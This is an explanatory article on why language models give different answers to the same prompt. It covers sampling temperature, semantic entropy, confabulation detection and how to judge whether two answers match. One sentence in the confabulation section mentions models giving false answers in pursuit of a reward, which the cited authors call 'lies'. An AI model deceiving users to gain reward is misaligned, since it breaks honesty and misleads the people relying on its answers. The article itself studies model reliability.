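# Semantic and surface variation across sampled outputs of language models

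## Why a model gives different answers to the same prompt

A large language model is a computer program that takes a text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation, which the user reads as an answer. Most models give different answers when asked the same question twice. Often only the wording changes, but sometimes the second answer contradicts the first. The two can also be different good answers to a prompt that has many, such as a request for a poem. This variation matters in practice. Contradictory answers to a factual question can't all be right, so disagreement can serve as a warning of error. If answers to a creative request hardly differ, every user gets much the same poem. In both cases, researchers have to distinguish changes in wording from changes in content, which is harder than it seems.

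### From scores to a text

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step, it scores every token in the vocabulary based on the prompt and the text produced so far. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model scores the vocabulary again.

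The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. The *output distribution* is the full set of these probabilities, one for each text that the model could produce for one prompt. This set is too large to write down. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible texts of only twenty tokens. One can, however, draw texts from the distribution.

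The simplest decoder does not draw at all. It takes the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. A sampling decoder picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Hydari and Iqbal's example is a customer-service system with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5 (look up the order), 1.35 (escalate the case), 1.0 (ask for clarification) and −1.0 (deny the request). The probabilities come from

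pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the *temperature*, a number that the operator of the model chooses. The same four scores give quite different probabilities at different temperatures:

| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

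Dividing the logits by a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, so the decoder samples from the model's own distribution. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) describes the practice of raising the temperature to get more varied text. As the temperature falls towards 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

The randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that determines a whole series of numbers from one starting value, the *random seed*. The decoder divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per token, each as long as that token's probability, then draws a number and takes the token whose interval contains it. At a temperature of 1, the interval for looking up the order runs from 0 to 0.637 and the one for escalation from 0.637 to 0.839, so a draw of 0.70 selects escalation. At a temperature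 of 0.5, the same draw selects looking up the order. If the model, the settings, the seed and the numerical details of the computation all stay fixed, the text is the same. A *resample* is another answer from the same model to the same prompt, with only the seed changed.

The longer a text is, the more likely sampling is to pick a less probable token somewhere in it. If every step resembled the one in the table, a twenty-token answer would contain only the most probable token at each step about once in 8,000 samples at a temperature of 1, and about once in 17 at 0.5. Real text has many steps where one token has nearly all the probability, so the true figures are less extreme, but two long samples are still seldom identical. Each token also becomes part of the context for the next, so one early difference can change the rest of the answer.

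Two other settings remove improbable tokens before one is sampled. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling ranks tokens by probability and keeps the shortest list from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the middle row of the table, setting p to 0.8 leaves only looking up and escalating. All of these settings change the distribution of answers, so a measurement of spread holds only for the settings used to draw the samples.

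A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports a test in which an open model, Qwen3-235B, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The texts differed because the load on the server varied. Computers round their sums, so the order of addition slightly affects the result, and servers order their additions differently depending on how many requests they process together. When two tokens have almost equal scores, this small difference can change which one scores higher. After Thinking Machines rewrote the computation so that the number of requests did not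 affect the result, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Commercial services are cautious about promising repeatable answers. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes answers at a temperature of 0 as "mostly deterministic" and says that using a fixed seed makes repetition a best effort, not a guarantee. Some services do not let users set the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k from their requests. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer posted an error message indicating that the model accepted only the default temperature of 1. Anyone who tests such a model has to use the service's own sampling settings and cannot assume that only the seed differs between runs, because the server load changes too.

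### Three ways for answers to differ

Getting a model to vary is easy, then. It is less easy to say what sort of variation one has got.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) includes repeated samples from Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 Chat 70B. When asked which European country has fado as its national music, the model answered "Portugal" in one sample and "Fado is the national music of Portugal" in another. This is *surface variation*, in which the wording, order or format differs but the answer stays the same.

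The same model described the protein STARD10 differently each time it was sampled. It described the protein as regulating the cell's internal skeleton in one sample, inhibiting an enzyme involved in meiosis in another, and regulating fat metabolism in a third. These answers differ in meaning, which is *semantic variation*. Only the third even roughly matches the reference answer, that STARD10 is a lipid transfer protein.

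Suppose someone asks for a name for a grey cat and gets "Ash", "Pewter" and "Smudge" in three samples. This is also semantic variation, but it falls within the prompt's *permitted variation*, meaning the ways in which answers can differ without any of them being faulty. To distinguish this case from the protein example, we have to look at what the prompt asked for as well as how the answers vary.

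### Entropy over strings and over meanings

The usual measure of spread is Shannon entropy, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon. For answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

with ln the natural logarithm. If one answer has all the probability, H is 0. If n answers are equally probable, H is ln n, so three equally probable answers give 1.10. In between, H rises as the probability spreads over more answers or spreads more evenly.

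The result of this formula depends heavily on what counts as an answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) show this in *Semantic Uncertainty* with two invented sets of answers to the question "What is the capital of France?"

| Answers | Probabilities | Entropy over strings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris / Rome / London | 0.5 / 0.4 / 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Paris / It's Paris / London | 0.5 / 0.4 / 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

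When entropy is computed over strings, each distinct text counts as a separate answer. In both rows, the three terms are 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.347, 0.4 × 0.916 = 0.367 and 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230, which add up to 0.94. The entropy is therefore the same for a model that splits most of its probability between two capitals and a model that puts nine tenths of it on Paris, written in two ways.

To fix this, Kuhn and colleagues define the probability of a meaning as the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it. They call the entropy over meanings *semantic entropy*. "Paris" and "It's Paris" then count as one answer with probability 0.9, and the semantic entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.33. In the first row, no two answers share a meaning, so the entropy stays at 0.94. For a real model, one has to estimate semantic entropy from a handful of samples, and there is more than one way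 to do this.

### Confabulation

If the model assigned the 0.9 probability to Rome instead of Paris, the semantic entropy would still be 0.33, because entropy measures how spread out the answers are and not which of them is true. It can still help detect errors that vary from one sample to the next.

Farquhar and colleagues call such an error a *confabulation*, a fluent claim that is wrong and arbitrary, where "arbitrary" means that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets the mutant protein KRAS G12C. A confabulating model sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D, given identical instructions. The accompanying blog post from the Oxford research group OATML, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, gives the corresponding test,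 which is to ask again with another seed and see whether the answer changes.

The definition requires an answer to be both wrong and arbitrary. This excludes the cat's names, which are arbitrary but not wrong, and popular misconceptions learned from training data, which the model repeats whatever the seed. Farquhar and colleagues also exclude systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation, and false answers that a model gives in pursuit of a reward, which they call "lies". All these errors look alike to the user, as confident false sentences, and are commonly grouped together as "hallucinations". Farquhar and colleagues consider this grouping unhelpful because the errors have different mechanisms and need separate treatment. Their own method relies on disagreement between samples, so it cannot detect a self-consistent error, which the model repeats in every sample.

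In the sotorasib case, the correct answer also depends partly on luck. A user who asks once and reads "G12C" gets the correct answer, but another seed would have produced "G12D". Resampling can show that both answers are arbitrary, but the user still has to check a source outside the model to find out which one is true.

### Scoring a warning signal

Does high entropy in fact go with wrong answers? Researchers test this on questions whose answers they already know, and most of them report the result as an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name is forbidding but the number has a plain reading. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. (Farquhar and colleagues phrase it in terms of confidence, with right and wrong exchanged, which comes to the same thing.)

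Suppose a model answers three questions correctly and two incorrectly. For each question, a tester samples ten more answers and computes their semantic entropy.

| Model's answer | How the ten resamples divide | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 10 | 0 |
| Right | 10 | 0 |
| Right | 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| Wrong | 5, 4 and 1 | 0.94 |
| Wrong | 9 and 1 | 0.33 |

Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs. In five of them, the wrong answer has the higher entropy. In the sixth, the wrong answer's entropy is 0.33 and the right one's is 0.69. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect signal scores 1.

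An AUROC measures only the ranking. Doubling every entropy in the table would leave it at 0.83, so it doesn't determine the entropy at which a system should decline to answer.

### The order of work

Anyone comparing resamples of a prompt should first decide what variation is acceptable, because otherwise the cat's three names will look like an error. The next step is to choose a standard for when two answers count as the same. In the France example, the drop from 0.94 to 0.33 came entirely from treating "Paris" and "It's Paris" as one answer. Other cases are less obvious. Queens is part of New York City, so whether the Feynman texts disagree about his birthplace depends on how fine a difference the reader cares about. One can then sort the samples into *meaning clusters*, groups of answers that mean the same thing by the chosen standard, and measure how the samples spread over the clusters.

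An entropy of 0.94 may come from a gap in the model's knowledge, a question with two readings, or a request that invited variety. The cause should be identified before the variation is corrected, because training a model to vary less would help in the protein example but make the cat names worse.

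## Classifying prompts by how much their answers may vary

The question about fado and the request for a cat's name are easy to classify, since answers to the first may differ only in wording and answers to the second may differ in the name itself. Many prompts are harder because some parts of the answer must be correct while others are open, so one has to decide how much each part may vary.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts prompts into eight categories by how much their answers may vary. Each category has its own standard of *functional diversity*, the differences between answers that a user would find meaningful for that task.

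### Eight kinds of prompt

The categories range from prompts whose answers anyone can check to prompts with no reference answer. The checkable parts of an answer must be correct in every sample, and the rest may differ. The example prompts below come from Jain and colleagues, and the third column states what their definitions imply.

| Category | Example | What must hold in every answer | What may differ |
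|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | The answer | Wording |
| Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country. | The country is Spanish-speaking | Which country |
| Random generation | Roll a make-believe 6-sided dice. | A number from 1 to 6 | Which number |
| Objective problem-solving | How many divisors does 196 have? | The result | The method |
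| Subjective problem-solving or design | Design a room for comfort and minimal energy consumption. | The design serves both aims | The solution and the strategy behind it |
| Encyclopedia inquiry | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Credible references support the facts | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. | It is a riddle | Tone, genre, theme, point of view, structure |
| Advice or opinions | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The advice fits the request | The view or recommendation |

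In the divisor problem, one solution may factorise 196 into 2² × 7² and another may start from 196 = 14², but both have to arrive at nine divisors. Answers to design problems may vary more. When the task was to fix a door knob with star-shaped screws without a screwdriver, one GPT-4o answer suggested gripping the screw head with pliers and another suggested holding the knob in place with a rubber band. Both are possible fixes, but they can only partly be checked without the door.

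Encyclopedia questions are harder still, because answers that seem to differ only in perspective can also differ on the facts. When the question was whether any major country had reinstated the death penalty after prohibiting it, one answer cited Pakistan and another the United States. Jain and colleagues list the pair as an example of two factual perspectives. But Pakistan had suspended executions without abolishing the penalty, so the first answer is correct only if a suspension counts as a prohibition.

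The same number of distinct answers therefore means different things for different prompts in the table. If a question has a single correct answer, two distinct answers in five samples mean that at least one is wrong, but if the prompt asks for a riddle, they mean that the model is repeating itself. Variety in one part of an answer also doesn't guarantee that the other parts are sound. Jain and colleagues count distinct solutions to a maths problem by comparing the methods and assuming that the results agree, so they have to check accuracy separately.

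### Whether people see the same differences

Jain and colleagues tested whether these standards match what people notice. They used 105 pairs of answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, with fifteen pairs in each of seven categories. Twenty-two professional annotators labelled every pair "same" or "different". Eleven were told only to mark a pair as different if a user would probably find the difference meaningful. The other eleven saw the definition for the pair's category. The majority votes of the two groups had a Spearman correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated rankings.

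The paper evaluates automatic measures by their correlation with the general group's votes. Its introduction gives correlations of 0.93 for language models that judge each pair using the category's definition, 0.81 for embeddings and 0.67 for vocabulary. The results table in the version of 21 April 2026 has the same order but slightly different values, with 0.90 to 0.94 for the three judge models, 0.78 for embeddings and 0.63 for vocabulary.

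An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The vocabulary measure is cruder, being 1 minus the share of distinct words that two answers have in common. For example, "Portugal" and "Fado is the national music of Portugal" share one word out of seven, so their difference is 0.86 even though they give the same answer. "The award went to Hadoop" and "The award went to Eclipse" share four words out of six, so their difference is only 0.33 even though they contradict each other.

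The judges' lead over embeddings comes mostly from four categories (one correct answer, many correct answers, random generation and advice), where all three judges matched the majority on every pair. On creative writing, embeddings scored 0.79, higher than two of the three judges, which scored 0.67 and 0.74. Annotators also agreed least on creative writing, where their labels matched 74% of the time, compared with 99% for questions with one correct answer. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was only 0.26 on creative writing in the general group and 0.33 in the group that was shown the definition. Each category has only fifteen pairs, so a few changed votes would shift any of these figures substantially.

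The annotators labelled fifteen maths pairs, but several said they did not know enough mathematics to follow the solutions, and Jain and colleagues left maths problems out of the results. The study therefore provides no evidence that users care about the method of a proof or calculation.

The study's design also gives some reason to discount the headline figures. Before starting, every annotator, including those in the general group, saw eight worked examples, one per category, with labels that two of the researchers and all of the judge models had agreed on. The general group had therefore already seen how the standard was applied. The annotators also judged only whether two answers differed, not whether they were allowed to differ. The researchers themselves decided that a riddle may vary and the name of a capital may not, and the study could not have shown that decision to be wrong.

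### Other ways of sorting prompts

Prompts can also be ranked by how many correct answers they have, rather than sorted into categories. Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Generation Space Size*, compare the size of the set of all correct answers to a prompt with the size of the set the model would produce. If the model's set is too large for a factual question, it contains false answers, and if it is too small for a creative request, the answers are too alike. Because nobody can count the correct answers to a prompt like "Write an email", they built 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one clearly has more correct answers than the other. For instance, "Write an email" has more than "Write an email to Dan".

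Ranking prompts by how much their answers may vary avoids disputes over category boundaries, but the tester must still decide which differences to count. The divisor problem has one correct result and several correct methods, so its rank depends on whether the tester counts differences in method.

The evidence suggests that a model's own samples are a poor guide to how much variation is acceptable in the answers to a prompt. Yu and colleagues tested eight measures on five small open models and counted how often each measure gave the higher score to whichever of two prompts had more correct answers. The best measure for each model was right between 60% and 75% of the time. Semantic entropy was right 48% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These results may be partly due to the models, since any measure has little to detect when a model writes the same email regardless of the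 recipient.

Prompts labelled "open-ended" also differ in how much their answers may vary. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues had GPT-4o sort short English queries from real users into 26,070 that allow several valid answers and 8,817 that do not. They divided the open-ended queries into six categories and 17 subcategories. Creative content is the most common, at 58%. Explanations of concepts make up 23.6% (a query can have more than one label), and a good explanation can take many forms but must be factually correct.

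Wigler and Tsfasman (2026), in *Reach Into The CHOIR*, looked more closely at 100 prompts from this collection. They asked nine models for ranked lists of answers, many times over, grouped the items into concepts and gave each prompt a width:

W = log(1 + C) × (1 − min(R, 0.35) / 0.35)

C is the number of distinct concepts, and R is the average overlap between the ranked lists of different models. A prompt's width increases with C and decreases with R, reaching zero at an overlap of 0.35. If C stays the same and R rises from 0.07 to 0.28, the width falls to a quarter. Twenty-four of the 100 prompts ended up in the lowest band. The narrowest included paraphrases, prompts that call for a named answer and stories with heavily prescribed content. This is a useful warning about benchmarks, but the score has the same weakness as any computed from outputs, because a wide prompt would also look narrow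 if all nine models gave the same unoriginal reply.

Other researchers sort prompts by why their answers vary. For *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) built 539 sets of three questions, using GPT-5 to rewrite existing questions and people to check the results. In each set, one question has a single correct answer, one has several, and one lacks a detail needed to answer it. One of their examples asks for an officially recognised Indo-Aryan language of India spoken mainly in the Jammu region, and the answer is Dogri. If the question asked for any one of India's officially recognised Indo-Aryan languages, there would be many correct answers. If it said "that region" instead of "the Jammu region", the only sensible reply would be to ask which region.

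The division matters because each case calls for a different response. A model that lacks the knowledge should look the answer up or decline. If many answers are valid, it can offer several, and if the question is ambiguous, it should ask. Jain and colleagues have no category for ambiguous questions, although their term for prompts with many correct answers, "underspecified", might suggest that they do. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" is underspecified in their sense because it leaves the choice open, whereas a question about "that region" is ambiguous because the person asking has a particular region in mind and hasn't named it.

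*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) proposes a similar division into input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and decoding randomness, but notes that they overlap. For example, an ambiguous prompt can also make sampling more random by spreading the model's probability over several readings. Such schemes are better suited to diagnosing variation than to deciding which variation to permit, because knowledge gaps depend on the model, while the permitted variation should be the same for every model tested.

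### A record for each prompt

In practice, a short record of what is fixed in the answer and what is free is more useful than a category name. The record should also include any required frequencies, since some prompts call for particular ones. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, separate these prompts from open-ended ones that only need variety, and give a fair coin as an example. If a model answers "heads" a hundred times in a row, each answer is acceptable but the series is wrong. The user may state the distribution or leave it implied, as in a game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who looks for patterns. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) likewise treats output coverage and distributional alignment as separate goals, so a model can produce every valid answer but in the wrong proportions.

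| Prompt | Fixed | Free | Target distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many divisors does 196 have? | Nine | Method, wording | None |
| Name an animal that lives in the desert. | One real desert animal | Which animal | None |
| Flip a fair coin. | Heads or tails | Which of the two | Half and half |
| Suggest one gift for a friend's 25th birthday. | A single, suitable gift | The gift and the reason for it | None |
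| Write a 300-word story set in the Great Fire of London. Keep the dates right. | Length; real events and their dates | Characters, plot, tone, point of view | None |

A target applies to the long run, not to each batch of samples. Ten flips of a fair coin give five heads and five tails only about a quarter of the time, so a six-to-four split is not evidence of a fault.

The story in the last row is a mixed prompt, so a single score for the whole text would mislead. Suppose one sample follows a baker's daughter and another a Dutch sailor, and in both the fire breaks out on 2 September 1666. Both samples are fine, although they differ in almost everything else. Now suppose two samples tell the baker's daughter's story in nearly the same words, but one moves the outbreak to 1665. Any measure of overall similarity would rate the second pair as more alike, even though it contains an error and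 the first pair doesn't. The tester has to extract the dates and check them like answers to a factual question, then compare the rest by the standard for creative writing.

Mixed prompts are common outside fiction too. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) uses a scheme based on purpose, in which answers should agree for the sake of factual accuracy and safety but vary for the sake of usefulness to the user and fair representation of social groups. Its example question, "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?", involves several of these purposes. Statements about drugs and doses have to agree with the medical evidence in every sample, but the suggested treatments can range from medicines to therapy.

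These demands are compatible because they apply to different parts of the answer, but demands can conflict when they apply to the same part. Dhingra cites medical work in which leaving out a patient's age and race avoids stereotypes but can make a diagnosis less accurate. Dividing the answer into parts does not help in such cases, and Dhingra acknowledges that the framework does not resolve them.

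The question about pain also shows a limit of comparing resamples. A patient who reads only one answer doesn't benefit if another seed would have suggested physiotherapy. If the patient needs to see the range of treatments, each answer has to include it. A record entry under "free" means that samples may differ there, not that they must.

### What a wrong classification costs

A model may invent alternatives if someone treats a factual question as an open one. Jain and colleagues measured this by asking for five responses to each of 53 prompts with a single correct answer, most of them hard trivia questions. When told only to give different responses, GPT-4o gave 1.94 distinct answers on average, and the extra answers had to be wrong. When told that the prompt had one correct answer, it averaged 1.00. The 1.00 is less impressive than it looks, because the model wrote all five responses in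 a single output and could copy its first answer, which may itself have been wrong.

The opposite mistake is to classify a story request as having one correct answer. The model is then instructed to keep its answer the same, and users get the same story each time. How much variety this loses depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, produced an average of 1.47 functionally different responses when asked for creative writing five times at a temperature of 1. It produced 4.20 when also instructed to vary the creative elements, which is part of a sampling technique described in a later section.

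Misclassification also distorts error detection. A model that names ten desert animals with equal probability has an entropy of 2.30, while one that varies between Paris, Rome and London as the capital of France has an entropy of only 0.94. A system that declined to answer whenever entropy exceeded 1 would refuse to name a desert animal but would still give a wrong capital. Goloburda and colleagues found the same problem in practice with three open models, whose uncertainty scores tracked answer quality best when each question had one correct answer, and less well when there were other sources of variation.

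In Jain and colleagues' paper, two of the researchers independently classified about 200 prompts and disagreed on 11. Three commercial models from 2024 and 2025 chose the same category as the researchers for 82% to 86% of prompts, while two small open models did so for only 56% and 46%. Confusing a design problem with a request for advice matters little, since both allow different solutions, but confusing either with a factual question changes what counts as an error in an answer.

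### Who decides when the intent is unclear

In principle, the user decides how much the answers to a prompt may vary, but the tester usually has only a one-line prompt and can't ask the user. Even the standard example of a question with one correct answer, "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?", is ambiguous. The answer is Mexico by population and Argentina by area. Two samples that name different countries may both be right, and the tester can't tell without knowing which sense of "largest" the user meant.

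A prompt can also look open-ended when its answers should all mean the same thing. Jain and colleagues discuss the prompt "Rephrase in few words: 'The government should do more'". It allows many wordings, but a faithful paraphrase can have only one meaning, and a model that treated the prompt as a request for opinions would attribute views to the user that the user hadn't expressed. A prompt's broad topic isn't a reliable guide to how much its answers may vary either. Jain and colleagues mapped published categories of ChatGPT use onto their own eight categories, and found that "practical guidance" could be either problem-solving or advice, while "seeking information" matched four of the eight.

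For a test set, two people can fill in the record separately and treat any disagreement as a sign that the prompt needs to be rewritten or dropped. Jain and colleagues settled their 11 disagreements by discussion and dropped six further prompts that did not fit, for instance because they referred to a missing document. A deployed model has to decide by itself. It can ask the user what they meant, and Yu and colleagues connect asking such questions with considering too many possible answers. If asking is impractical, a cautious rule is to keep fixed anything that would become false if it changed and let the rest vary. This may reduce variety, but it keeps invented facts out of the answer.

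A company that runs a chatbot may want less variation than the question allows. Dhingra notes that businesses usually require reproducible replies from their chatbots and treat inconsistent answers to the same question as a compliance failure. A shop's chatbot might therefore have to recommend the same gift to everyone who describes the same friend, even though a dozen different gifts would be suitable.

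People other than the user can also have a stake in how much answers vary. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, proposes a framework in which stakeholders supply their own context and values for judging whether outputs are too uniform, and illustrates it with gender bias in a model's answers to an open-ended story prompt. Someone who wants a bedtime story may not mind whether the hero is a boy or a girl. But if nearly every hero across thousands of stories is a boy, a user who has read just one can't see the pattern. So the user's intent can't determine whether the record for that prompt should include a target distribution.

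## Deciding when two answers count as the same

Recording which parts of an answer a prompt fixes is useful only if someone can tell whether two samples agree on those parts. If the question asks which country has fado as its national music, "Portugal" and "Fado is the national music of Portugal" clearly agree. Many pairs are harder to judge, such as a year and a full date, or a specific drug and the class it belongs to. Researchers use several rules for such pairs, and the rules give different results on the same answers.

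### Entailment in both directions

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Under *bidirectional entailment*, two answers mean the same if each entails the other, given the question. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" pass this test. "Paris is the capital and largest city of France" doesn't match either of them, because neither entails that Paris is the largest city.

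Kuhn and colleagues attach the question to both answers before comparing them, because short answers are often not statements. The word "Paris" entails nothing on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it makes the same claim as the full sentence "The capital of France is Paris." To compare answers, they use a version of DeBERTa, a small language model, trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with human labels. For each pair of texts, the model outputs "entailment" if the second text follows from the first, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" otherwise. They run the model on each pair of answers in both orders and count the answers as the same only if it outputs "entailment" both times.

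This rule counts two answers as different whether they get a "neutral" or a "contradiction" label. "It launched in 1998" does not imply "It launched on 1 October 1998", so that pair gets a "neutral" in one direction. "It launched in 1998" and "It launched in 1999" get a "contradiction".

A general-purpose language model can do the same job with suitable instructions. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for most of their experiments, with a prompt that gives the question and both answers and requests one of the three labels. They chose it because its labels agreed well with those of human raters and led to good detection of confabulations. Some newer prompts don't use entailment. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses a yes-or-no question, "Do Answer 1 and Answer 2 give the same answer to the question?" The score is the probability of "yes" divided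 by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and an answer joins an existing group if its best score is at least one half. This method is convenient, but the prompt doesn't define "the same answer", so the grouping depends on how the judging model interprets that phrase.

### One launch date, four entropies

Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat 70B when BSkyB, a British satellite television company, launched its digital service. Of the samples they print, one gives 1998 and two give 1 October 1998. The samples do not conflict, but the method put the year and the full date in separate clusters, found high semantic entropy and flagged the answer as a confabulation. Entropy over strings did not flag it. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the mistake to "overly sensitive semantic clustering". They consider the difference between the day and the year probably irrelevant here, but acknowledge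 that it would matter in other contexts.

Ten hypothetical answers to the same question show the size of the effect. Four are "1998", four are "1 October 1998", one is "October 1998" and one is "1999".

| Answers count as the same if they share | Sizes of the groups | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The exact claim | 4, 4, 1, 1 | 1.19 |
| The month, where they give one | 5, 4, 1 | 0.94 |
| The year | 9, 1 | 0.33 |
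| The decade | 10 | 0 |

Every row uses the same model and the same answers. Only the *granularity* changes, meaning how large a difference must be for two answers to count as different. When answers are grouped by exact claim, the model looks less certain than the one in the first section that divided its probability between Paris, Rome and London, but it looks perfectly certain when they are grouped by decade.

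The right row depends on what the answer is for. A quiz player needs the year, so only the "1999" is a problem. A lawyer whose contract runs from the day of the launch needs the day, which six of the ten answers don't give. A historian sorting inventions by decade can use all ten.

The second row also depends on how the tester treats missing details. The four answers that say only "1998" form their own group because they give no month, though they are consistent with October. If an answer without a month could match any month in its year, the groups would be 9 and 1 again, and the entropy would fall from 0.94 to 0.33. The tester therefore has to decide how fine a difference matters and whether an omission counts as a difference.

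Linguists use "granularity" for a property of the text itself. In *Granuscore*, Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) define it as the level of abstraction at which a text refers to something, so "San Diego" is finer than "California", which is finer than "the United States". They distinguish it from the amount of detail. "The skateboarder won the competition and set a new record" gives more detail than "The skateboarder won the competition", but it refers to the skateboarder and the competition at the same level. They also note that speakers often choose a coarser description when they are unsure. If the same is true of a language model, the four answers that give only "1998" could be a sign that it is less sure of the day. A tester who groups answers by year would lose that sign, which would matter to the lawyer but not to the quiz player.

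### Looser rules, and what they hide

Kaur, Samplawski and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI*, argue that requiring entailment in both directions creates too many groups. They compare the answer "Paris" with a longer one that names Paris as the capital and also praises its romance and its two thousand years of history. Both answers give the same capital, but the short one doesn't entail the long one. Their rule takes the higher of the two entailment scores, so entailment in one direction is enough to group two answers.

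It is hard to tell how much the either-direction rule helps. Kaur and colleagues measured a system's accuracy when it withholds its least certain answers, averaged over every possible amount of withholding. With GPT-4 as the grader and scores adjusted for answer length, the average over two models rose from 84.6 to 85.2 on one set of questions and from 84.7 to 85.3 on another. These gains are small, and they may not all come from the either-direction rule, because the new method also changed how an answer joins a group.

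The either-direction rule also has a weakness, because a vague answer can follow from precise answers that contradict each other. In the question about sotorasib, "KRAS" follows from both the right answer, "KRAS G12C", and the wrong one, "KRAS G12D", so the rule counts it as the same as each. The groups can then depend on which answer comes first, as the next section discusses.

For short claims from biographies, Farquhar and colleagues went back to DeBERTa and used a similar rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. The ban on contradictions mainly guards against mistakes by the entailment model, since a statement can't both entail and contradict another unless one of them is self-contradictory. The rule also requires entailment because a lack of contradiction is weak evidence that two answers match. "It launched in October"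 doesn't contradict "It launched in 1998", but the two share no information.

| Rule | "1998" and "1 October 1998" | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment both ways | Different | Splits answers that differ only in detail |
| Entailment in either direction | Same | Merges a vague answer with rival precise ones |
| No contradiction | Same | Merges answers with nothing in common |
| Same final answer | Up to the judge | Changes with the judge's reading of "same" |
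| Same clinical action | Not applicable | Merges different reasons for one treatment |

Whether two answers should count as the same depends on why one is comparing them. Asked why Isaac Newton is famous, a model might mention the laws of motion in one sample and his work on light in another. Neither answer implies the other, but they are compatible because both are true. If the aim is to catch errors, they can count as the same, since only incompatible answers show that at least one must be wrong. They should count as different if the aim is to find out whether users see a range of perspectives.

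Omissions need similar care. Even when two answers don't contradict each other, they should be treated as different if the part missing from one would change what the reader does. Omissions about the launch date are usually harmless. But suppose a patient on blood thinners asks what to take for a headache. One sample recommends ibuprofen, and another says that ibuprofen would help but is dangerous together with blood thinners. A judge that looks only for the name of a drug would count these answers as the same, although the first could lead to a serious bleed.

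### Judge prompts with opposite rules

Published prompts differ on whether answers that vary in specificity count as the same. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini sort answers to ambiguous questions under this instruction: "If two answers differ in date, number, or specificity, keep them separate." In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) had GPT-5-mini group answers to medical exam questions if they shared the same core clinical idea, "even if they differ in wording, level of detail, or additional explanation". The first prompt would split the BSkyB answers, while the second, if adapted to dates, would merge them.

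Both choices suit their studies. Tang and colleagues are looking for the separate readings of a question, and two dates may belong to two different events, so merging them wrongly could lose a reading. They also reduce harmless variation by instructing the model to write full names and standard forms of dates. In the medical study, answers that lead to the same diagnosis or treatment are equivalent for the doctor, however long the explanation. The prompts are therefore not interchangeable, and entropies from the two studies are not comparable.

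A detailed prompt can still leave some cases unresolved. Testoni and Calixto instruct the judge to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class and to separate answers that recommend different drugs. Ceftriaxone and cefotaxime are different antibiotics of the same class, so both instructions apply and the judge has to choose. They acknowledge that such grouping is "inherently underdetermined", because several groupings can be reasonable.

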